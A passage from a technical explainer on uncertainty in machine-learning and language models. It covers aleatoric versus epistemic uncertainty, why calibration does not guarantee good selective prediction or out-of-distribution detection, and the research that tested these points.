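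Suppose that for each pair of sentences in a test set, 60% of annotators choose the most popular label. A model whose probabilities exactly match the annotators' vote shares has a confidence of 0.6 in each answer. Its answers always match the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% and its ECE is 0.40. To reach an ECE of zero, it would have to assign a probability of 1 to labels that 40% of annotators did not choose.

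Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes on each pair of sentences. Its creators had picked pairs on which no more than three of the five original annotators agreed. An oracle that output the exact vote shares had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a fine-tuned classifier from 2019. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, the model was badly wrong about the votes on fewer pairs, but it also matched them almost perfectly on fewer pairs.

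These results count against a paper by Wang and colleagues from the same year. According to Baan and colleagues, that paper recommended ECE as an alternative to measuring the distance from human votes, and temperature scaling as a way to reduce that distance.

The problem lies more in the choice of target than in calibration. The oracle's 0.6 is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator picks the label, but the test scores it on whether most annotators do. If the test instead compared each answer with one randomly chosen annotator's label, the oracle would be right 60% of the time and therefore calibrated. The right target depends on the task. When a question has a factual answer, such as the capital of Australia, confidence in Canberra should not be 0.6 just because 40% of people get it wrong.

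Baan and colleagues propose comparing a model's probabilities on each input with the shares of annotators who chose each label. This is stricter than calibration because the two must match on every input, not just on average. A model that passes is left with only aleatoric uncertainty. The comparison requires many labels per input, which most datasets lack, and someone has to distinguish real disagreement from careless annotation.

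### Attempts to separate the two kinds

The usual way to separate the two kinds is to give the same input to several models, such as copies of one network trained from different random starting points, and compare their predictions. If every copy outputs 0.5, the uncertainty appears to be aleatoric, as with the fair coins. If half of them output 0 and half output 1, it appears to be epistemic. The standard formula uses entropy, which is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part. The difference between them, called mutual information, reflects disagreement between the models and is the epistemic part.

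Ulmer and colleagues applied this to language. They compared eight types of model, some trained from scratch and some based on the pre-trained model BERT, on tasks in English, Danish and Finnish. When they tracked uncertainty through individual Finnish sentences, the mutual information was low, which suggests that most of the total uncertainty was aleatoric. This evidence is weak because they inspected only a few sentences, and because models trained on the same data can lack the same knowledge and so agree when all of them are wrong.

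Researchers can check such estimates on images that many people have labelled. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested twelve methods on ImageNet. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Some of this correlation is real, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi et al. estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. So the formula splits the total uncertainty into two numbers, but in practice they mostly measure the same thing.

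Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues instead used a larger language model as a stand-in for the truth. In Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, they found tokens on which a small model, LLaMA 7B, was uncertain. They counted this uncertainty as epistemic if the much larger LLaMA 65B had almost no uncertainty about the same token, and as aleatoric if the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one.

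They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the small model's internal activations as input, to predict which case applied. The probe had no access to the large model's output. It reached an AUROC of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the entropy of the small model's own probabilities reached 0.54. Entropy scored low partly because they compared only tokens on which the small model was about equally uncertain. Without further training, the probe still scored 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on a question-and-answer forum. The small model's activations can therefore help distinguish kinds of uncertainty even when the amount of uncertainty is about the same.

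The scores somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the test left out tokens on which the large model's uncertainty was intermediate. Including them lowered accuracy from the mid-80s to about 75%. The large model also has gaps in what it has learned, and the procedure counts uncertainty as aleatoric when it comes from something neither model has learned.

A second method needed neither a probe nor a larger model. They gave the small model a prompt followed by one of its candidate next tokens, then repeated the prompt and measured how readily the model copied the token. They expected it to copy the token if it lacked the relevant knowledge, but not if several continuations were reasonable. The AUROC was about 0.7 for LLaMA 7B, but close to chance for the Pythia models.

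### Higher-order calibration

A more rigorous solution is to toss each coin twice. Two tosses of a trick coin always agree, while two tosses of a fair coin disagree half the time. For a coin with chance q of heads, the probability of one head and one tail is 2q(1 − q). Half the observed rate of disagreement therefore estimates E[q(1 − q)], the aleatoric part, without our knowing q for any coin. For the bent coins, the two tosses disagree 42% of the time, which gives the correct 0.21.

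*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) builds a general theory on this idea. In its example, a model gives each X-ray in a set a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half of the bones clearly need a cast, half clearly do not, and the model cannot distinguish them. The two situations produce the same data when each scan has one doctor's label, but two independent labels per scan would reveal the difference, because they differ only on ambiguous scans.

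Their models predict a mixture of probabilities instead of a single one, such as "half of these scans have probability 0 and half have probability 1". A model is higher-order calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive the same mixture, the true probabilities follow that mixture. They prove that such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those inputs, for any data distribution. Two labels per input are enough if uncertainty is measured by q(1 − q), as here, but entropy requires more.

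They tested the method on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people, using half for calibration and half for testing. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as the number of labels per image increased, with a clear gain beyond two labels. The images that the method rated highest in epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views that people still recognised easily, and those it rated highest in aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

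The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate when an input can be labeled only once. Several people can label the same text, but nobody can observe twice, under the same conditions, whether a patient returns to hospital. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues point out that this limit is inherent in the problem. If a model cannot distinguish between the inputs in a group and each has only one outcome, no analysis of those outcomes can separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

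### Criticism of the division itself

So far, epistemic uncertainty has meant the variation in q, but Kirchhof and colleagues show that researchers do not agree on this or any other definition. Their example amounts to a learner who has ruled out every possibility for a coin except "always heads" and "always tails". The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it is defined as the number of possibilities that remain, since only two are left. A third group of researchers measures it by distance from the training data, so the answer depends on what else the learner has seen.

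They also argue that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down in conversation. If a user asks when the Harry Potter film was released without naming a country, the answer is uncertain. That uncertainty looks aleatoric given the question as written, but a chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, makes a similar objection and proves it. Suppose all the training data are tosses of fair coins, and the question is how a trick coin that nobody has tossed will land. Under the standard measure, mutual information, this uncertainty is entirely epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as what more training data would remove, but more fair tosses would remove none of it, while a single toss of the trick coin would remove it all. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty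 that more data from the same source would reduce from the kind that only data from a different source would reduce. A language model's uncertainty about a fact that appears only in a private document would be of the second kind, and so may much of its uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

Young also proves that training can reduce the disagreement between models to zero without changing the epistemic uncertainty. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the low mutual information that Ulmer and colleagues observed.

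*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024, published at ICML 2025) proposes defining uncertainty in terms of a decision someone has to make. Her uncertainty is the loss she expects from her best action, and the reducible part is how much she expects further data to lower that loss. This uncertainty is the variance used for the coins if the loss is squared error, and entropy if it is log loss.

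The result about the coins still holds despite these criticisms, because it specifies both q and what the forecaster could find out. But the criticisms show that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean little unless we specify what further information is available. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful, for instance when choosing which examples to add to a training set. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives another use. If a request is ambiguous, an agent should ask the user what she meant, and if a fact is missing, it should look the fact up or hand the task to someone else. The agent can't tell from a calibrated 0.5 which to do. But 0.5 is enough for someone who has to decide without learning anything more, since a bet on heads is worth the same whichever bag the coin came from.

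## Why good calibration does not ensure good selective prediction

Calibration concerns whether a model's probabilities are accurate, but selective prediction only requires the model to rank its answers with the wrong ones near the bottom. A well-calibrated model can fail to rank its answers this way, even when a badly calibrated one succeeds.

### Measuring a selective predictor

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) define a selective predictor as a model that gives an answer to each input x, paired with a score g(x), which is usually the model's confidence. The system gives the model's answer if g(x) is at least a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Selective risk is 1 minus selective accuracy.

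The model in the earlier example gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers everything, so coverage is 100% and the risk is 30%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts coverage to 50% and the risk to 20%.

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. With a good score, the curve stays near zero at low coverage and rises to the model's overall error rate at full coverage. With a random score, it is flat. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this area doesn't combine the risks at different thresholds in a meaningful way. One problem is that it gives much more weight to errors on the most confident answers. Among 200 answers, an error on the most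 confident one adds over a thousand times as much to the area as an error on the least confident one.

The other common summary is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the 200-answer example, the right answer has higher confidence in 38% of such pairs, the two tie in 48%, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 14%. The AUROC is therefore 0.38 + 0.48/2 = 0.62.

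AUROC doesn't measure the model's accuracy. A model that is right half the time can reach at most 62.5% accuracy at 80% coverage, even if its confidence ranks the answers perfectly, because at most 50 of the 80 answers it gives per 100 questions can be right. A model that is right 90% of the time reaches 90% with a random ranking. So AUROC is a fair way to compare two confidence scores for the same answers, but it doesn't show which of two models will give better answers.

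### Changing the confidences without changing the order

Let f be a strictly increasing function, which means that f(a) > f(b) whenever a > b. Replace every confidence g(x) with f(g(x)), and the threshold τ with f(τ). Then

g(x) ≥ τ exactly when f(g(x)) ≥ f(τ)

so the system answers exactly the same inputs as before, and its answers are the same too. Coverage and selective accuracy do not change. This holds for every threshold, so the whole risk-coverage curve stays the same. AUROC also stays the same, because it depends only on which of two confidences is higher, and f never reverses or ties a pair.

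Calibration has no such protection, because it compares the confidence itself with accuracy. The table applies several changes to the 200 answers.

| Confidence of the two groups | ECE | Accuracy at 50% coverage | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.05 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 0.999 and 0.998 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 0.002 and 0.001 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.62 |
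| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 70% | 0.50 |

The first four rows have the same order, but their ECE ranges from zero to 0.70. The last row is the constant model from earlier. It is perfectly calibrated, but it gives both groups the same confidence, so the operator has to choose at random which half to answer and gets no benefit from abstaining.

At the opposite extreme is a model that is also right on 70% of questions, but gives every right answer a confidence of 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51. Its AUROC is 1, and with a threshold of 0.515 it answers 70% of the questions without a single error. But it is badly calibrated. With ten equal-width bins, all its answers fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.517 and the accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE is 0.183. If each value has its own bin, the ECE is

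0.7 × |1 − 0.52| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.51| = 0.489

The model that gives 0.52 to its right answers and 0.51 to its wrong ones is easy to repair. Changing 0.52 to 1 and 0.51 to 0 makes it perfectly calibrated, and a few labelled answers are enough to discover that change. But no function of the confidence can separate the constant model's right answers from its wrong ones, because the model gives every answer the same confidence. Separating them requires other information, such as the question or the model's internal activations.

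(Perfect calibration does rule out a misleading order, because answers with a higher confidence are then right more often. A perfectly calibrated model that uses at least two different confidences therefore has an AUROC above 0.5. How far above depends on how widely its confidences spread, which is the resolution in Murphy's split of the Brier score.)

### What calibration adds

An operator who sees only the scores 0.52 and 0.51 cannot tell that the threshold should go between them. If she wants answers that are at least 90% likely to be right and sets the threshold to 0.9, the system never answers.

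With calibrated confidences, the accuracy of the accepted answers equals their average confidence, so a threshold of 0.9 gives an accuracy of at least 90%. She can also predict the accuracy and coverage of any other threshold without labelling new answers. With the original 200 answers, she would expect 90% accuracy at a threshold of 0.9, but only 80% of the accepted answers are correct. After recalibration, those same answers have a confidence of 0.8, which matches their accuracy. Even with the constant model, she can see from its confidence of 0.7 that filtering on this score won't give her 80% accuracy if she needs it.

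A user can also set a threshold without calibration by labelling a few hundred answers, sorting them by score, and finding the point at which accuracy drops below the target. But they would have to return to the labelled answers for each new target. They also wouldn't know how likely any single answer is to be right, which they need to know if some errors do more harm than others. Both approaches assume that future questions resemble the ones used for testing, and selective question answering gets harder when questions come from a new domain.

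### The gap to an ideal selector

Rabanser and Papernot compare real selectors with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is a, the ideal selector's accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the ideal selective accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of 70%, and 0.7/0.8 = 87.5% at a coverage of 80%. The gap is the difference between this ideal and the real selective accuracy. In the 200-answer example, the gap at 50% coverage is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Averaged over all coverages, it is 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the constant model and zero for the model that assigns confidences of 0.52 and 0.51.

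Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap:

gap ≤ label noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical error + other errors

Label noise is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The ideal selector would have to predict this random noise, so a real selector usually can't match it.

Approximation error comes from a model that is too weak. It answers some inputs wrongly that the best possible classifier would get right.

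Ranking error is the only term that concerns the order of the scores. Every answer has some true probability of being right. The ranking error is the accuracy of the share c of answers for which this probability is highest, minus the accuracy of the answers the system accepts. It is zero if the system accepts the answers with the highest probability.

Statistical error arises because the test set is finite. It shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as many. The remaining error comes mostly from training that stopped short of the best solution and from test data that differ from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot also list thresholds chosen on too few examples and ties between scores.

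Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of its questions and a 0.5 chance on the other half, and its confidence is unrelated to which half a question is in. At 50% coverage, its selective accuracy is 70%. Ranking the questions perfectly by the model's chance of being right would give 90%, so the ranking error is 0.2. The ideal selector's accuracy is 100%, which leaves a gap of 0.1. This gap is label noise if those questions have no settled answer, and approximation error if a better model could answer them. Reordering the scores would not remove it in either case.

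(The terms overlap in practice. A larger model may make fewer mistakes and also have a better idea of which answers are doubtful, so one change can shrink two terms.)

What would the best score be? *Know When to Abstain* (2026) applies a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and concludes that the best rule compares two likelihoods: how often the observed evidence occurs with right answers, and how often it occurs with wrong ones. If r is the ratio of the first to the second and a is the model's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

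P(right) = a·r / (a·r + 1 − a)

With a = 0.7, evidence that is three times as common with right answers raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.875. P(right) strictly increases with r, so ranking answers by either one gives the same order. The best selector can therefore use r without turning it into a calibrated probability.

### Temperature scaling against ensembles

If recalibration only stretches or squeezes the confidence scale, it should improve ECE and leave the gap unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories). They compared plain softmax confidence with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which adjusts doubtful labels during training), and an ensemble (the averaged predictions of five separately trained copies of the network).

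Temperature scaling lowered ECE for all three classifiers but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training improved both a little. For the smallest network, it lowered ECE from 0.142 to 0.116 and the average gap from 0.086 to 0.081. The ensembles reduced the gap most. Averaging five networks can change the order of the answers, because the networks tend to agree on easy images and disagree on hard ones. Some of the improvement may come from the ensemble's better predictions rather than from the change in order.

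Temperature scaling doesn't always preserve the order exactly. It does with two labels. If the top score leads the other by Δ, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

and for any fixed temperature T this rises with Δ. The answers are always in order of Δ, whatever the temperature. This also applies to P(True), where a language model rates its own answer, if the probability covers only the tokens "True" and "False".

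With more labels, the confidence depends on the top option's lead over each of the others:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ₁/T) + exp(−Δ₂/T) + …)

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three labels. The scores are shifted here so that none is negative, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

| Input | Scores | Leads over the other two | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
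| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| B | 3, 2.9, 0 | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

A selector would accept A before B at temperature 1, but B before A at temperature 3. At a low temperature, confidence depends mostly on how far the top score is above the second-highest, and B's lead is only 0.1. At a high temperature, all the other scores matter, and B's top score is further above the average of its three scores than A's is.

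They argue that such swaps are rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak because A and B, though equal only at a temperature of about 1.7, stay swapped at every temperature above it. The experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. Rabanser and Papernot cite mixed earlier results. A 2023 study of 523 ImageNet classifiers found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction, but a 2022 paper argued that calibration can make it worse.

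Some recalibration methods damage the ranking of answers by confidence. Histogram binning gives all answers in a bin the same confidence, so a system that accepts only some of them must choose at random. Isotonic regression also creates ties wherever its fitted curve is flat. Methods that adjust each label's score separately can make the ranking worse by reordering answers. According to Rabanser and Papernot, a 2024 study found that binning and these label-by-label methods consistently lowered AUROC.

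### A first test on a language model

Rabanser and Papernot also ran a small experiment on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google. They tested the post-trained versions with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). They measured confidence as the probability of the first answer token.

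The larger model had a smaller average gap on both tests, which the paper takes as evidence that greater capacity narrows the gap. But a more accurate model has a smaller gap even if it ranks its predictions no better. If predictions are ranked at random, selective accuracy equals the overall accuracy, a, at every coverage, and the average gap is a × ln(1/a). The last column of the table gives this value.

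| Model and test | Accuracy | Average gap | Average gap with a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 |
| 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 |
| 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 |
| 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 |

In all four rows, the real gap is between 35% and 37% of the random gap. So although the larger model gave more right answers, by this measure it was no better at separating them from its wrong ones.

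For the smaller model, the gap on MMLU also depended heavily on the questions. It was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest, where people and language models agreed least. The second figure is close to 0.37, the highest value that a random order can produce at any accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate label noise, since people and models also disagree on questions that are simply hard.

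Temperature scaling again lowered ECE without narrowing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both. Rabanser and Papernot call these results preliminary. They point out that small changes to the prompt can outweigh these effects, and that researchers have not agreed on how to turn the probability of a longer answer into a score for abstaining.

### Calibration and ranking across language models

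Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. They obtained three confidence scores from each response: the geometric mean of its token probabilities, a number the model stated, and a separate language model's judgment of how certain the wording sounded, based on hedges such as "probably" and "might".

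Calibration, measured by ECE, correlated only weakly with ranking, measured by AUROC, and the correlation was close to zero for confidence based on hedges. Accurate models did not necessarily do well on either measure. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate but had poor calibration and ranking, while a Qwen3 model that was about 15 percentage points less accurate did well on both with each kind of confidence.

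Their study also shows that malformed responses can produce a high AUROC. The hedges of some of the smallest models gave surprisingly high AUROCs, but Tao and colleagues found that these models often failed to follow the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge rated such responses as uncertain, and many were also wrong. This score would help an operator filter out malformed responses, but it doesn't show that the models could detect their own likely errors.

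A correlation across models also reflects differences between them in size, training and accuracy. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) instead compares four scores on a single model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The scores are verbalised confidence, the probability of the whole answer, the similarity of repeated answers (sample consistency), and CoCoA, which combines the previous two. On three of the four tasks, the best-calibrated score was not the best at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

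| Task | Lowest ECE | AUROC of that score | Highest AUROC | ECE of that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Verbalised, five samples: 0.146 | 0.646 | CoCoA: 0.687 | 0.160 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (answers in a passage) | CoCoA: 0.062 | 0.844 | CoCoA: 0.844 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Sample consistency: 0.134 | 0.793 | Answer probability and CoCoA: 0.841 | 0.147 and 0.167 |
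| GSM8K (school mathematics) | CoCoA: 0.081 | 0.786 | Answer probability: 0.838 | 0.104 |

The ECE figures for answer probability and CoCoA should be read with caution because neither score is naturally a probability of being right. To calculate ECE, Hobelsberger and colleagues cut off the most uncertain 2% of values and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. Another equally reasonable rescaling would have given different ECE figures, though the choice hardly affects AUROC because it hardly changes the order of the scores. Each task also had at most about 500 questions for most scores, so the small differences may be due to chance.

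Accepting only answers with a CoCoA score above 0.8 still raised accuracy on all four tasks: from 68% to 89% on GSM8K (at 39% coverage), from 61% to 87% on TriviaQA (53%), from 89% to 96% on SQuAD (72%), and from 79% to 91% on BoolQ (33%). All four accuracies are above 80%, as one would hope from a threshold of 0.8. But an ideal selector would have made no errors at these coverages, because each is lower than the model's overall accuracy on that task.

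On GSM8K, a model asked to state its confidence just once did badly on both measures. Its stated confidence averaged 99%, but only 65% of its answers were right, and its AUROC was 0.55.

### Long answers and reasoning

When a long answer is partly right, an operator would prefer to flag the doubtful parts instead of withholding the whole answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tests more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six kinds of generated problem, such as multiplying matrices, predicting a program's output and listing every animal mentioned in a passage. Each problem has one correct output, so a program can mark every part of a model's answer without a human or a model as judge.

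They scored the outputs at two levels, such as the entries and rows of a matrix. Confidence ranked the rows much better than the entries. When they compared entries only within the same output, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Calibration was about the same at both levels, so an operator who looked only at ECE would have missed how poorly confidence ranked the entries.

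Amit and colleagues also compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, in which only one model was trained to reason through a problem in text before answering. Accuracy was 78% higher in the reasoning models, in relative terms, and ECE improved by 61%, but AUROC was 23% lower. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step had a similar but smaller effect. In a statistical analysis, the higher accuracy accounted for the improvement in ECE, and reasoning had no significant further effect.

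Other studies found that reasoning helps. Tao and colleagues report that it improved calibration markedly and AUROC modestly. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, gave models more computation for reasoning and found that they answered more questions correctly and with more confidence. (More confidence in right answers doesn't by itself show better ranking, because confidence in wrong ones may rise as well.)

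The difference may come from how the studies measured confidence. Amit and colleagues used only the tokens of the final answer and ignored the reasoning before it. If a model has already worked out a matrix in its reasoning, the final answer is mostly a copy, and its tokens may have probabilities near 1 even if the calculation was wrong. Tao and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions and included confidences that the model expressed in words. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Even if the drop in AUROC is real, it doesn't mean users get worse answers at a given coverage, because the reasoning models are much more accurate.

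Amit and colleagues found a second trade-off, between methods of recalibration. Binning gave the lowest ECE at both levels but harmed ranking, as expected from the argument about ties. Among the raw scores, the highest token probability was best for calibration by a tiny margin, but the sum of the tokens' log probabilities was clearly best for ranking.

### Attempts to combine the two aims

One response is rank-calibration, which Huang and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024. It requires only that answers with higher confidence be right more often on average than answers with lower confidence. The scores can be on any scale, so rank-calibration also applies to scores that aren't probabilities. The model that uses 0.52 and 0.51 passes this test, and so does every perfectly calibrated model. But a constant confidence of 0.7 also passes, because there are no higher and lower confidences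 to compare, so the test can detect scores that order answers misleadingly but misses scores that are uninformative.

Another response is to recalibrate and abstain together. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* because methods such as temperature scaling have only one or a few adjustable numbers, which is often too few for a complex set of inputs. If a model is overconfident on X-rays from one machine and underconfident on those from another, no single temperature can correct both. Selective recalibration trains a selector to reject a chosen share of the inputs while it fits the recalibration to the rest, so it could reject the images from one machine and correct the others. The accepted answers then have trustworthy probabilities, but those answers aren't necessarily the most accurate, because the selector is trained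 to keep inputs that are easy to recalibrate. An operator who mainly wants few errors would need a different selector.

In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) build abstention into fine-tuning, so that the model learns to do well on the questions it answers. They report better abstention than standard methods on TriviaQA and on tests of common sense and medical concepts, with accuracy still high.

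Multicalibration, a stricter form of calibration, would also improve ranking. It requires confidence to match accuracy within many overlapping groups of inputs, as well as overall. A model that always reports 0.7 confidence fails this test if it is right on 90% of algebra questions and 50% of history questions. To pass, it would have to report higher confidence on algebra than on history, which would also rank the more reliable answers first. If a model were calibrated within every group identifiable from the available information, nobody could use that information to rank its answers better.

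Rabanser and Papernot turn this idea into a practical check by training a small second network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence is missing information that could improve how predictions are ranked. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the second network did little better than the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-100 it clearly beat both the plain and the temperature-scaled confidences, and its advantage was larger still on photographs of 196 types of car. Only the ensembles' confidences predicted errors about as well as the second network on all three datasets.

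## Why good calibration does not ensure detection of unfamiliar inputs

Calibration concerns the probability that a model's answer is right, whereas out-of-domain detection needs the probability that the input came from a different source than the training data. Neither probability determines the other, because a model can be right about text from a new source and wrong about text from a familiar one.

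### Familiar or unfamiliar, easy or hard

Suppose a classifier has learned from film reviews to label a review favourable or unfavourable. The table compares a perfect detector with one that flags every input on which the classifier has low confidence.

| Review | Case | Calibrated confidence | Perfect detector | Low-confidence detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A wonderful film with a superb cast." | Familiar, easy | High | Accepts | Accepts |
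| "Gorgeous to look at, but I kept checking my watch." | Familiar, hard | Low | Accepts | Flags |
| "Wonderful food and superb service." | Unfamiliar, easy | High | Flags | Accepts |
| "The curry was so hot I cried, and the waiter laughed." | Unfamiliar, hard | Low | Flags | Flags |

The low-confidence detector is wrong about both the mixed film review and the plain restaurant review, even though the classifier's confidence is appropriate in each case. "Wonderful" and "superb" mean the same thing in restaurant reviews as in film reviews, so the classifier should be confident about the restaurant review. Lowering its confidence there would help the detector but make the classifier underconfident.

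Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on IMDB film reviews and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. It labelled 95.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.5% of the film reviews. When they used its top probability to tell the two sources apart, the AUROC was only 0.67. A classifier trained on SST-2, a collection of shorter film reviews, did worse at detection (0.58), although it labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly. They explain that a well-calibrated model is also confident in the answers it gets right on unfamiliar data.

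In one of their tests, detection was worse than chance. A model trained on RTE, a small set of sentence pairs, correctly classified 75% of new pairs from that set and 82% of pairs from SNLI, a different set. The AUROC was 0.45, so the model's confidence tended to be higher on the unfamiliar SNLI pairs.

They also give a mathematical reason. Split a review into its topic t and its opinion words w, and assume that the topic is independent of the label and of the opinion words. Bayes' rule then gives

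P(favourable | t, w) = P(t) P(w | fav) P(fav) / [P(t) P(w | fav) P(fav) + P(t) P(w | unfav) P(unfav)]

and P(t) cancels. If "superb" appears in 9% of favourable reviews and 1% of unfavourable ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the probability is 0.9. It makes no difference whether half of the training reviews have this topic or one in a million. Under this assumption, even an ideal classifier's confidence carries no information about the topic. (Real reviews only roughly fit the assumption. "Predictable" is a complaint about a plot and praise for a delivery service.)

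Some unfamiliar inputs have no correct label. A film-review classifier that receives a recipe still has to choose between "favourable" and "unfavourable", and with two labels its top probability can't fall below 0.5. Low confidence is a more useful warning here, because the recipe may contain few of the words the classifier relies on. When Arora and colleagues trained a classifier on five categories of news and tested it with articles from 36 others mixed in, its top probability had an AUROC of 0.79 for distinguishing the two groups.

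They compared this with a detector that ignores labels. It fine-tunes a small language model, GPT-2, on the training texts and flags any text to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability. It reached only 0.60 on the news articles, but it did better than the classifier's confidence on 11 of the 12 dataset pairs that differed mainly in topic or style, scoring, for example, 0.78 on IMDB against Yelp and 0.99 on SST-2 against Yelp.

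### How the two main detectors work

The simplest detector uses the classifier's top probability. The operator runs the classifier on held-out examples from the training domain, records the top probability for each, and picks the threshold that 95% of them exceed. If that threshold is 0.62, the detector flags a new input with a top probability of 0.55 and accepts one with 0.70.

The other main detector measures distance from the training data. Before it produces an answer, a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and similar texts tend to have embeddings that are close together. The operator stores the embeddings of the training texts and measures how far a new text's embedding is from them. One version takes the distance to the k-th nearest stored embedding, for example the tenth. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, starts from the average embedding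 of each label:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new embedding, μ is the average embedding for one label, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the training embeddings vary in each direction. The detector uses the smallest distance to any label's average. Because of Σ, a deviation counts for more in directions where the training embeddings vary little. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 10 in another, and variations in the two directions are uncorrelated. A text 3 away from the average in the first direction has a squared distance of 9, while a text 10 away in the second has a squared distance of 1. As before, the operator sets the threshold so that 95% of held-out familiar texts pass.

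A common measure of both detectors is FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that wrongly pass as familiar at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. If 950 of 1,000 film reviews pass, and so do 200 of 1,000 restaurant reviews, FPR95 is 20%. A perfect detector scores 0% and a random one 95%. (Arora and colleagues report the reverse, which is the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The two figures aren't comparable.)

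By this measure, confidence can be no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested several confidence-based scores on BART, a pre-trained model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The test mixed in unfamiliar sentence pairs from two other datasets. FPR95 was above 95% for SNLI, which has the same task and labels, and above 92% for QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

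### Detection before and after fine-tuning

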